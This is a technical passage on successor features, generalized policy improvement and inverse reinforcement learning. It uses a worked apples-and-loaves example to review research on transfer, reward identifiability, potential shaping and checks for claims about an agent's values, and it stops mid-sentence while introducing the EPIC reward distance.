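Each policy's value is linear in w, and Q* is the maximum of these linear functions. With finitely many states and actions, we need to consider only the deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many, so Q* is piecewise linear. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves this for optimal values but also calls the function concave. A maximum of linear functions is convex, because no single policy can do better on average over two weight vectors than using the best policy for each. For example, the best plan from the start is worth 1.8 under both (2, 1) and (1, 2), but only 1.62 under their average, (1.5, 1.5).

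For positive weights w₁ on apples and w₂ on loaves, there are three plans to compare:

| Weights | Best plan from the start | ψ of the plan | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ more than 1.5 times w₂ | left, apple | (0.9, 0) | 0.9w₁ |
| neither more than 1.5 times the other | right, platter | (0.54, 0.54) | 0.54(w₁ + w₂) |
| w₂ more than 1.5 times w₁ | left, loaf | (0, 0.9) | 0.9w₂ |

The last two columns are related. Suppose that π is optimal for the weights w. If the weights change by a small vector δ, the agent can still follow π, so

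Q*(w + δ) ≥ ψ^π·(w + δ) = Q*(w) + ψ^π·δ

Q* therefore lies on or above the plane that touches it at w and has slope ψ^π. If Q* is differentiable at w, its slope there must be ψ^π. At (2, 1), the best plan's value has slope (0.9, 0), so raising the weight on apples by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the value, and a small change in the weight on loaves makes no difference. At (1.8, 1.2), two plans tie at 1.62, so Q* has a crease there and no single slope.

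The successor features of an optimal agent are thus the derivative of its best value with respect to its weights, and they contain information about those weights. An observer who knows what is in each room and learns that ψ for going left is (0.9, 0) can conclude, without seeing w, that the agent values an apple at least as much as a loaf.

The similarity of two agents' successor features is weak evidence of how similar their values are. Agents with weights (2, 1) and (200, 1) have identical successor features because they act identically. Weights of (1.51, 1.49) and (1.49, 1.51) are almost the same, yet ψ for going left changes from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.9) between them.

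### Early transfer experiments

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman studied this problem in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), soon after the first paper on successor features. Their agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal with a reward of 1, and they moved the goal from time to time. The agent had one feature per state-action pair, so missing features couldn't explain any failure. It kept a single set of successor features and adjusted them as it learned, while the comparison agent learned its Q-function directly.

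When Lehnert and colleagues moved the goal by one cell every 400 episodes, an agent that kept its old successor features did much better than one that started afresh. Such a move barely changes the best routes, so the old successor features were still nearly right. They then moved the goal from corner to corner every 100 episodes. The agent with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode, against 99.5 for the comparison agent.

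That success depended on how the agent explored. Each time the goal moved, the agent first acted at random and then gradually relied more on its own estimates, which gave it time to replace the old forecasts. In another run, it chose randomly 30% of the time throughout. It learned the first goal, ran out of time on the next one, and did well again only when a goal like the first came back. Outdated forecasts are probably not the whole explanation for this failure, because that run also limited episodes to 200 steps instead of 4,000, which gave the agent less chance of finding the new goal by accident.

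Lehnert and colleagues also constructed two small environments that differ only in two rewards. The best action in a later state differs between them, and this alone changes the successor features of an earlier state. They concluded that successor features don't transfer between optimal policies and can serve only as a starting point for learning new ones. This conclusion holds for an agent that keeps one set of successor features, but it doesn't rule out keeping several.

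In *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert and Littman (2019) compared an agent that learns linear successor features with one that learns Q directly from the same features by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the next one. If the features express the reward exactly, and both agents start from the same Q-values and see the same experience, their Q-values stay identical after every update. Learning ψ for one policy therefore gives no better Q-values for the current reward than ordinary learning does, and helps only when the reward changes.

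They also propose learning the successor features of a policy that picks every action equally often, so that the forecasts don't reflect anyone's preferences. They look for features from which a linear map can predict the next reward and the features' own successor features. They prove that, with one feature per group of states, if exact linear prediction is possible for one policy that depends only on the groups, it is possible for all such policies.

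In the example, ψ for going left under the random policy is (0.45, 0.45), which contains no trace of a taste for apples. But multiplying it by (2, 1) gives 1.35, so the agent would go right and miss the apple. To act well, it has to use what it has learned as a model of the world and work out a new policy from it. Lehnert and Littman show that this is possible with one feature per state. If Ψ is the successor representation under the policy and Ψₐ is the same table for taking action a first, then the transition probabilities for that action are

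Pₐ = (Ψₐ − I)Ψ⁻¹/γ

This calculation removes the policy, but it needs the full table. Counts of apples and loaves aren't enough, because a forecast of (0.9, 0) for going left would also fit a left room that never had a loaf.

Lehnert and Littman tested their features by compressing the 100 cells of a grid into 50 groups and then changing the goals and barriers. Features that predicted the best Q-values in the old grid grouped distant corners together because those corners were equally far from a goal. In the new grid the corners required different actions, and the agent couldn't finish within 5,000 steps. The features learned from the random policy grouped neighbouring cells, and an agent using them often found a good route with less data than one that built a complete table of the new grid.

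### Storing several policies

Barreto and colleagues' own remedy is generalized policy improvement (GPI). The agent multiplies the successor features of each stored policy π₁, …, πₙ by the new weights and picks the action with the highest result:

π(s) = argmax over a of maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a)·w

Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state. If each stored Q-value is accurate to within ε, the resulting policy's value can fall below that of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

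With only the apple-taking policy stored, the agent with reversed tastes goes right, as before. This is consistent with the theorem, because the agent gets 1.62, more than the 0.9 it would get by following the stored policy. If the agent also stores the policy of going left for the loaf, it finds the best plan for all positive weights. With weights (1, 1), for example, both stored policies go left and get 0.9, but GPI goes right and gets 1.08.

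Barreto and colleagues also limit how far GPI can fall short of the best policy for the new weights, when the stored policies are optimal for weights w₁, …, wₙ:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Here φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. If the stored forecasts are exact, the argument goes like this:

1. Let δ be the largest difference between the new reward and the reward for stored task j on any step. Replacing one reward with the other changes the value of any given policy by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).
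2. The new best policy therefore loses at most δ/(1 − γ) if we judge it by the old reward, and under that reward the stored policy is at least as good. Judging the stored policy by the new reward costs at most δ/(1 − γ) more. So the stored policy falls short of the new best one by at most 2δ/(1 − γ).
3. GPI does at least as well as the stored policy. The two rewards differ by φ·(w − wⱼ), which is never more than φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖.

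For the agent with reversed tastes and one stored policy, the limit is 20 × 1 × 1.41, or about 28, while the actual loss is 0.18. Like Filos and colleagues' limit, this one depends on the choice of basis. It rises to about 63 when the features are loaves and total items. Stopping the derivation at 2δ/(1 − γ) would give 20 in both bases. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that the link between distance and performance depends on the features, and leave open how to choose features so that nearby weights lead to similar policies.

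In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) work out which policies to store. They aim for a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every weight vector under consideration, and prove that GPI over such a set is always optimal. Their algorithm starts with weight vectors that put all the weight on a single feature. It then looks at weight vectors where the best stored policy changes, because the largest remaining shortfall from the optimal value must be at one of them.

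In the example, the algorithm first learns one plan for an agent that wants only apples and another for an agent that wants only loaves. The crease between these plans is at weights (0.5, 0.5), where each plan is worth 0.45 and the platter is worth 0.54, so the algorithm next learns the plan of going right. It finds no shortfall at the new creases, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and stops.

GPI can work with fewer policies, as it did with two in the example. Alegre and colleagues found the same in a grid world where a submarine collects treasure under a time penalty. Their agent could recover the behaviour of the entire coverage set after learning three policies.

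Alegre and colleagues consider only non-negative weights that add up to 1, which they say loses no generality. Fixing the total loses none for positive weights, because scaling them leaves the best policy unchanged. Excluding negative weights does lose generality, and which reward functions it excludes depends on the basis. The guarantee covers the agent that prefers apples when the features are apples and loaves, because its weights are (2, 1), but if the features are loaves and total items, its weights are (−1, 2) and the guarantee no longer applies.

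### Adding the policy as an input

Storing a separate ψ for each policy becomes impractical when there are many tasks. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, instead train one network for a whole family of policies. They start from networks that estimate the best Q-value for any task, given its weights. In such a network, they point out, the weights play two roles, because they determine both the reward and the policy that the agent will follow. Universal successor features separate the two:

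Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

The task vector z selects the policy that is optimal for the reward φ·z, and w evaluates that policy. In the example, going left has these values:

| Task vector z | ψ for going left | Q with w = (2, 1) | Q with w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The 0.9 in the top row combines the old forecast with the new weights. Changing z as well gives the correct value, 1.8. In ordinary use, z and the weights are the same vector. For example, the agents in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) choose the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z. The agent's weights appear in both factors, so its Q-values are no longer linear in them. An investigator who wants to know what a change in values would do has to change the weights in both places.

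An agent can also combine universal successor features with GPI by trying several task vectors and taking the best result. Borsa and colleagues extend the earlier limit to this case. One term depends on the distance from w to the nearest task vector z that the agent tries, and another on the network's largest forecast error for any of these vectors. Trying more vectors is therefore not always safer. Including w itself makes the distance zero, but if the network was never trained near w, its forecast there may be poor, and the second term can grow.

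Unlike any single forecast, the whole family of forecasts doesn't depend on one agent's tastes. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) develops this idea by keeping the set of all successor features that some policy can achieve and choosing the member whose dot product with the reward weights is largest. For going left in the example, the set contains (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and every point on the line between them, since an agent can reach those points by choosing randomly between the apple and the loaf. This set is the same for every agent that enters the room, so here the successor features describe the world and the weights describe the agent's values.

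This is hard to achieve fully outside small problems. A grid with 100 cells and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰. A trained network covers only the part of the family it has learned well. The successor features that describe what a particular agent will do are still only one member of that family, and which member depends partly on the agent's values.

### Changes in the environment

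Successor features also depend on the environment's dynamics. Suppose the door to the left room jams half the time, which ends the episode without any food. Then ψ for going left falls to (0.45, 0) and its value to 0.9, so the agent goes right, even though its weights are still (2, 1). A change in an agent's successor features can therefore reflect new values, new surroundings or both.

Features that contain no information about the agent's preferences can still fail when the dynamics change. Lehnert and Littman trained features on a simulated lock with three dials, one of which spun at random. The features ignored that dial, which reduced 125 states to 25. The features sped up learning on a lock with a different combination, even though one of the other dials now turned the opposite way. But when a different dial spun at random, learning was slower with the features than without any compression.

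*Robust Successor Features* separates the dynamics from the forecast in the same way that successor features separate the reward. It assumes that the transition probabilities are also a weighted sum of known features, with their own weights p, and writes

Q = pᵀτw

where τ is a matrix of forecasts. The network that computes τ takes as inputs a task vector and a set of reference dynamics. If p differs from the reference dynamics, the formula is exact only for the first step. After that, τ still assumes the old dynamics, much as an outdated ψ assumes the old policy. The limit on GPI's loss therefore gains two terms. One is small if a single stored task has similar dynamics. The other requires all the stored tasks to have similar dynamics, because any of them may supply the highest Q-value and so determine the action.

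The experiment used a 3 × 4 grid with one good exit, one bad exit and a small cost for each step. The agent moved as intended with a certain probability and otherwise slipped sideways. The researchers varied this probability and the step cost, and tested each agent on 620 combinations of the two. Policy accuracy is the share of states in which the agent chose the best action:

| Method | What varied in training | Policy accuracy | Mean error in Q |
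|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | step cost and slipping | 93.6% | 0.063 |
| Universal successor features | step cost and slipping | 86.7% | 0.131 |
| Robust version, fixed slipping | step cost | 86.8% | 0.186 |
| Robust version, fixed step cost | slipping | 91.3% | 0.263 |

The first two methods trained on the same four environments. Universal successor features have no input for the dynamics, so in effect they learned forecasts for an average environment. Their errors were smallest when the probability of moving as intended was close to its training average. The robust version received the true reward weights and dynamics during the test, so part of its advantage comes from information the baseline couldn't use. The versions in the last two rows trained on only two environments each, which makes them harder to compare with the others. Still, the method in the last row had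 the largest errors in Q but the second most accurate policy, which is a reason for caution when judging forecasts by behaviour.

### Revaluation experiments

Psychologists have designed experiments that distinguish these kinds of change. In a task described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with one change. In reward revaluation, the two rewards swap places. In transition revaluation, the third pictures swap places, each keeping its reward. Finally, participants choose between the two opening pictures, which they haven't seen since the change.

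Both changes reverse which opening picture is better. After reward revaluation, someone who relied on successor features would need to update only the weights. After transition revaluation, the forecasts for the opening pictures would be wrong, and nothing in the second phase would have corrected them directly. Participants make no choices along the way, so this design can't test whether they update forecasts that depend on their own later choices.

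A policy revaluation condition fills that gap. New rewards make a different choice best at a later stage, so the old forecast fails even though the environment works as before. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes this condition in a multi-stage decision task and compares people's choices with those of simulated agents. In the apples-and-loaves example, the three conditions look like this for an agent that updates its weights but keeps its old ψ:

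| Change | Old forecast, left and right | Correct value, left and right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: the apple's worth falls to 1.2 | 1.08 and 1.19 | 1.08 and 1.19 | right (correct) |
| Policy: the weights become (1, 2) | 0.9 and 1.62 | 1.8 and 1.62 | right (wrong) |
| Transition: the two rooms swap places | 1.8 and 1.62 | 1.62 and 1.8 | left (wrong) |

Adapting well to new rewards but badly to new transitions isn't enough to show that someone uses successor features. A person who plans with a model of the world could do the same if they learned about rewards faster than about transitions, and the alcohol study simulates such a planner. Policy revaluation is more informative because a planner that has learned the new rewards can work out the new best choice, while an agent with old successor features still expects to make its old choice.

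## What a Q-function or a policy can say about the reward

In a revaluation experiment, the experimenter chooses the rewards. An investigator who wants to know what an unfamiliar agent values has to work backwards from its actions to its policy, then to its Q-function, its reward, and its features and weights. The earlier in this chain the evidence comes, the less it narrows down what the agent values. As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* points out, if two rewards give the same Q-function, they also give the same results for anything computed from it, including the policy.

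The first four rows of this table assume that the investigator also knows the dynamics and the discount factor:

| What the investigator knows exactly | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| The Q-function and the policy it evaluates | how the reward depends on the next state |
| The probability of every action, and how the agent randomizes | also how the reward is divided between earlier and later steps |
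| The best actions in every state | also how much worse the other actions are |
| The routes of an agent that always acts optimally | also most of the reward in places it never visits |
| The policy, but not how the agent turns rewards into actions | everything |

### From the Q-function to the reward

Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the expected reward for every state-action pair:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(s′, a′)]

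In the apples-and-loaves example, taking the apple ends the episode, so its reward equals its Q-value, 2. Going left has a reward of 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. This calculation uses no features or weights and has only one answer.

Recovering the reward from a Q-function requires the right discount factor, dynamics and policy. If the investigator wrongly used a discount factor of 0.8, the reward for going left would come out as 1.8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2. If the investigator wrongly believed that the door jams half the time, or that the agent takes the loaf, it would come out as 0.9. Each mistake would make the agent seem to value walking left for its own sake.

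The calculation also depends on whether the agent is entropy-regularized, meaning that it maximizes reward plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of its choices. For such an agent's Q-function, one has to replace the expected next Q-value with the expected value of λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), where the sum runs over the actions in the next state. With λ = 1, the left room is worth 2.31 to this agent and going left is worth 2.08. An investigator who subtracted only the discounted value of the apple would find a reward of 0.28 for the walk.

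Even a perfect calculation gives only the expected reward. If the door really does jam half the time, an expected reward of 0 for going left could mean a reward of 0 whether or not it jams, or 1 when it opens and −1 when it jams. Both rewards give the same Q-function, but if someone repairs the door, the expected reward for going left stays at 0 under the first and rises to 1 under the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* proves that, wherever the dynamics change, rewards that fit the old Q-function can imply any new expected reward. This problem doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the state and the action. That is plausible for picking up food, but less so for a gamble, where the reward depends on the outcome.

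### Approximate critics

If every Q-value of a trained critic is within ε of the truth, the recovered rewards are within (1 + γ)ε of the true rewards. This error can be large relative to the rewards, because each Q-value adds up many of them. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on every step, each Q-value is 100, so a 1% error in the Q-values can make a recovered reward wrong by 1.99, about twice the true reward. The damaging errors are those that differ between one state and the next. An error that raises every Q-value by 1 changes the rewards by only 0.01.

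Such errors are most likely in states that the agent rarely visits. The agent in the example goes left and may never have tried the platter. Suppose its critic assigns a value of 1 to the platter, instead of 1.8, and 0.9 to going right. The formula then gives a reward of 1 for the platter and 0 for the walk, which looks sensible. Any table of Q-values is the exact Q-function of some reward, so the formula can't show that the critic is wrong. The investigator has to compare the result with rewards that the agent actually received, or check how often the training data include the platter. These errors weaken claims about what an agent dislikes, because an agent has little experience of the things it avoids.

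### Potential shaping

Without the critic, the investigator can't tell when the reward arrives. Potential shaping takes any function Φ of the state, set to zero at the end of the episode, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward on each step. Let Φ be 2 in the left room, 1.8 in the right room and 0 at the start:

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
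| Go left | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Go right | 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Take the apple | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Take the loaf | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Take the platter | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

The shaped reward leads to the same behaviour as the original, although it seems to describe an agent that enjoys walking, doesn't care about apples and dislikes loaves. The agent loses on leaving a room what it gained on entering it, after discounting. In general, shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by Φ(s), so the differences between the actions' Q-values in that state don't change.

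The critic's Q-values differ between the two rewards, since an apple has a Q-value of 2 under one and 0 under the other. The advantages are the same under both, because they contain only the differences between actions' Q-values. An agent that stores advantages without Q-values therefore provides no more information about shaping than its policy does.

### Which rewards fit a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies entropy-regularized agents, which take every action sometimes and better actions more often. In the example, such an agent with λ = 1 goes left 61% of the time and, once there, takes the apple 73% of the time.

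Cao and colleagues prove that this policy is compatible with any value function v whatsoever. For each v, exactly one reward fits:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The policy therefore leaves one free number per state. The example has five unknown rewards and the policy gives two independent probabilities, so three numbers remain free, one each for the start and the two rooms. If we set v to zero everywhere, the rewards are −0.31 for the apple, −1.31 for the loaf, 0 for the platter, −0.49 for going left and −0.95 for going right. An agent with these rewards behaves exactly like the original one, but it would prefer the platter if one room offered all three. Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning in effect assume a constant v, which amounts to assuming that the agent ignores the future.

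*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also allows the reward to depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same entropy-regularized policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by redistributing reward over next states without changing the expected reward for any state and action. These rewards all rank policies in the same order, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment doesn't change.

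A policy that always takes the best action reveals much less. Rewards of 2 for the apple, 1.9 for the loaf and 0 for the platter would also send the agent left to the apple, but the second-best choice would then be the loaf, whereas under the original rewards it is the platter. An investigator who sees only the agent's routes learns even less, because they don't see what the agent would do in states off those routes. An agent that always goes right never has to choose between an apple and a loaf, so its route doesn't show which it prefers.

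*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, May 2026) extends the result for entropy-regularized agents to environments with infinitely many states and actions. For tasks of fixed length, the paper proves that two rewards lead to the same distribution of behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes on steps that have zero probability.

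They also cover the case where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In terms of successor features, subtracting the average of ψ over the agent's actions in a state from ψ(s, a) gives a difference vector. A change in the weights can't be detected exactly when its dot product with this vector is zero at every step the agent might take. In the left room, ψ is (1, 0) for the apple and (0, 1) for the loaf. Adding 1 to both weights raises the two values equally, so someone who watched only that room couldn't distinguish weights of (2, 1) from (3, 2).

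The choice between rooms does distinguish them, because the platter contains 1.2 items and gains more from the increase. But the effect is small. With weights of (3, 2), the agent would go left 57% of the time instead of 61%, and separating these rates by two standard errors would take about 500 walks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, if every change in the weights affects the agent's behaviour, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n observed episodes. But they measure the error by its effect on behaviour, so weights that hardly affect the agent's choices can remain very uncertain.

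### Watching the agent under different conditions

A second discount factor or environment can provide some of the missing information. Suppose we shape the reward with Φ = K in the left room and 0 elsewhere. The reward for going left rises by 0.9K, and the rewards for the apple and the loaf each fall by K. With γ = 0.9 these changes cancel at the start, but with γ = 0.8 they raise the value of going left by 0.9K − 0.8K = 0.1K. We can therefore infer K from how often an agent with γ = 0.8 goes left.

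Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify a reward up to a constant from the policies of two entropy-regularized agents that share it, if their discount factors or dynamics differ in a suitable way. The example is too simple to let the observer identify the reward this fully, because shaping both rooms by the same amount would still cancel. The observer could use two discount factors to learn how the foods compare, but not whether the agent likes walking.

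Skalse and Abate note that someone who has seen the agent under only one set of conditions may be unable to predict what it would do under another. With K = −10, the rewards are −9 for going left, 12 for the apple and 11 for the loaf. These rewards fit the original policy at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.8, they make going left worth 0.6 and going right worth 1.44, so the agent would go right, whereas under the true rewards it would go left.

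The distance between two rewards is measured here on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1. If the discount factor changes at all, some pair of rewards that fit the old policy equally well are at distance 1 under the new discount factor, except in environments where actions never affect the next state. The same is true of any change in the dynamics. This is a worst-case result, and it covers rewards with enormous gains and losses that happen to cancel. Limiting the size of the rewards would exclude many of these, but the limit would be another assumption about the agent.

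The two papers' results on dynamics are compatible. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, and that the investigator observes the agent in both environments. If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics, so observing the agent in more environments with the same discount factor can't resolve the ambiguity that shaping creates.

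### Restricting the reward to given features

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether this reward can be determined from the policies of two entropy-regularized agents that share it but act in different environments. The policies supply linear equations in 2n + d unknowns, which are each agent's value in each of the n states and the d reward weights. If the features are linearly independent and the matrix of these equations has rank 2n + d, there is exactly one solution.

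If some weighted sum of the features is the same on every step, one can add a constant to the reward without changing the policy. The rank is then at most 2n + d − 1, and if it equals this maximum, the reward is identified up to a constant.

In the example, apples and loaves are such restrictive features that a single entropy-regularized agent is enough:

1. Walking involves no food, so shaping must leave both walks with zero reward. This requires Φ to have the same value, K, in both rooms.
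2. Shaping then takes K from the reward for the apple, the loaf and the platter.
3. If an apple and a loaf each lose K, a platter with 0.6 of each must lose 1.2K. But it loses only K, so K is zero.

With these features, the weights must be (2, 1), but a different choice of features also gives a unique answer. If we assume that the agent cares only about loaves and about walking left, the only weights that fit are −1 per loaf and −0.36 for walking left. They give the same probabilities as before, 61% for going left and 73% for the apple. The first weights imply that the agent likes both foods, while the second imply that it dislikes loaves and is indifferent to apples.

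The theorem identifies which weights fit the assumed features, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses those features. Data from other environments might rule out one of these two descriptions, and the critic would too, because the second description gives an apple a Q-value of 0. But neither the data nor the critic could determine the choice of basis.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that an unrestricted reward can't be identified from any number of agents if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, an agent that can't affect the weather gets the same bonus for sunny days whatever it does, so its behaviour can't show whether it likes the sun. Leaving the weather out of the features may make the reward identifiable, but only by assuming that the agent doesn't care about the weather. This may not matter for predicting behaviour,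 and Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which a reward that fits two agents also leads to the best policy in a third environment.

### Preferences and planners

All these results assume that the investigator knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a "planner", which includes any biases and mistakes. An agent that goes left and takes the apple could then be any of these:

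| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best plan | 2 for the apple, 1 for the loaf, 1.8 for the platter |
| Chooses the worst plan | −2 for the apple, −1 for the loaf, −1.8 for the platter |
| Maximizes only the immediate reward | 1 for going left or taking the apple, 0 for anything else |
| Goes left and takes the apple whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

Every reward fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Seeing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same behaviour in every environment. Someone who tries to serve the agent's preferences using this evidence can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

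Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any planner and reward that fit the policy are together enough to compute it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The last two rows of the table add only a few lines of code to the policy, which makes them about as simple as possible. A realistic account of a person's biases and preferences would be more complex. The reversed version of that account would be about as complex as the original, so we couldn't use simplicity to choose between those two either.

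Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the right answer could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, a notion nobody has defined precisely.

Their solution is to add normative assumptions, which specify what counts as a preference and what as a mistake. They observe that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

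Skalse and Abate's results suggest that the assumptions can be fairly weak. An investigator may assume the wrong planner, but if both that planner and the agent's real one take every action sometimes and the best actions most often, the investigator will still infer a reward with the right best policies. This holds provided that the assumed planner could produce any policy of this kind and the dynamics and discount factor are correct. The investigator needn't know exactly how the agent makes mistakes, only that its mistakes are less common than its best choices. This is still an assumption about rationality, and it rules out, without evidence, a planner that chooses the worst plan. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore shows that we need some assumption of this kind, but it doesn't show that we need a detailed theory of the agent's psychology.

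### When the critic is open to inspection

Armstrong and Mindermann consider only behaviour, but with many artificial agents an investigator can also read the code and the critic. If the code trains the critic to predict discounted reward and then picks the action with the highest Q-value, the agent isn't choosing the worst plan or ignoring its rewards. The Bellman equation then gives the reward that the critic implies, with no ambiguity from potential shaping.

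Inferring the reward from a critic requires knowing what the critic does in the agent. In actor-critic methods, a separate network chooses the actions, and the critic helps to train it. That network may not choose the action that the critic rates highest, so the investigator has to check that the two agree. If the investigator finds a value-like signal inside a network that nobody designed as a critic, even its sign is uncertain, because an agent could behave the same way by minimizing a signal that rises as things get worse.

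We also can't separate preferences from mistakes by looking at a critic. If it gives the untried platter a value of 1, the agent might care less about platters than its training reward implies, or it might be wrong about them. The Q-values and the choices are the same in both cases. If the agent tries the platter, receives 1.8 and raises its estimate, that would be evidence of a mistake, but only if we assume that the reward signal is the standard for judging the agent's estimates.

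## Tests for a claim about an agent's values

The obstacles described so far suggest five checks for a claim about an agent's values. Two claims about the apples-and-loaves agent, whose weights are (2, 1), will serve as examples: "it prefers an apple to a loaf by 1" and "loaves have positive weight".

### Restate the claim as rewards for outcomes

The simplest check is to identify the outcomes in the claim, calculate their rewards, and repeat the calculation in another basis. With features (apples, loaves), an apple minus a loaf is (1, −1), and its product with the weights (2, 1) is 1. With features (loaves, items), the same difference is (−1, 0), the weights are (−1, 2), and the product is again 1. The claim that the agent prefers an apple to a loaf passes because it is true in both bases. The claim that loaves have positive weight fails because their weight is 1 in the first basis and −1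 in the second. It can easily be corrected to "getting a loaf adds 1 to the reward", which is true in both.

If the evidence is behaviour, the researcher should also apply potential shaping. The shaped reward from the previous section is 0 for the apple and −1 for the loaf. These still differ by 1 because the agent chooses between them in the same room. The claim "It prefers an apple to the platter by 0.2" fails this test because both have a shaped reward of 0. An agent that always takes its best action would also behave the same if every reward doubled. Without a fixed reward scale, its behaviour can therefore support the claim that it prefers the apple to the loaf, but not that it does so by 1.

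This check uses no new data, so it can only rule out badly formed claims. The claim "It prefers a loaf to an apple by 5" also passes.

### Refit the features and hold out data

The next check is to retrain the features with different random seeds and numbers of features. To compare two spans, the researcher evaluates both sets of features on the same states and regresses each set on the other. If the spans match, neither regression leaves much error. Comparing individual weights is much less useful because separate runs often find different bases for the same span.

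The fitted rewards for named outcomes should also agree across runs. Suppose one run learns a single feature, the number of items. With equally frequent apples, loaves and platters, its weight is 1.5, so the predicted reward is 1.5 for both an apple and a loaf, and the preference between them disappears. With two food features, the predicted rewards for an apple and a loaf differ by 1, and adding a third feature for music doesn't change this. This suggests that one feature was too few. But runs that share data and a training method can also share a mistake, so agreement between them is only moderate evidence.

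For the third check, the researcher fits the weights on some of the data and measures the residual reward on the rest. It's better to hold out whole kinds of outcome than random steps. For the agent that also values the music that comes with the platter, fitting on single apples and loaves gives the weights (2, 1) with no error, but the platter then has a predicted reward of 1.8 and a true reward of 2.8. A residual well above the noise in the rewards is evidence that the features don't cover everything the agent values, but it doesn't cast doubt on the preference for apples over loaves, where the difference in reward is still 1. If the features are supposed to work for many tasks, the researcher should hold out entire reward functions as well.

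This check needs reward labels or an accurate critic, and it can't detect a property that never varies in the data. A small average residual can also hide a wrong prediction about a choice, as it did in the music example, so the researcher should compare choices too.

### Change the rewards and the weights

The fourth check is to predict how the agent will respond to a change in rewards, then make the change. To test the claim that the agent prefers the apple to the loaf by 1, the researcher can offer a growing bonus for taking the loaf and let the agent learn. The agent should switch to the loaf when the bonus passes 1, and a switch at 0.3 would count against the claim. The prediction must use the successor features of the new best policy. As the revaluation experiments showed, an agent with the right weights can still choose badly if its forecasts are out of date.

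An agent that has stopped learning won't respond to new rewards, but the researcher can change its options instead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, while the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent does what the user wants until A becomes unavailable, and then it goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Likewise, taking away the apple would show whether the agent prefers the platter to a loaf. An agent that passes many of these tests might still fail another.

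The last check is to edit the weights themselves. Here too the prediction should start from outcomes. To raise the reward for an apple by 1 without affecting loaves, the researcher adds (1, 0) to the weights on apples and loaves, but (−1, 1) to the weights on loaves and items. Setting a weight to zero, a common way to test what part of a network does, is ambiguous for the same reason:

| Features | Weights with the loaf weight set to zero | Reward for apple, loaf, platter | What the agent does |
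|---|---|---|---|
| (apples, loaves) | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1.2 | goes left, takes the apple |
| (loaves, items) | (0, 2) | 2, 2, 2.4 | goes right, takes the platter |

Editing the weights works only if the agent uses them to choose its actions. If an analyst fitted them afterwards, the agent contains no such weights to edit.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Several of these checks compare whole reward functions, and simply subtracting one from the other would count differences that don't matter. Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to remove differences of shaping and scale. It first replaces each reward R with a standard version:

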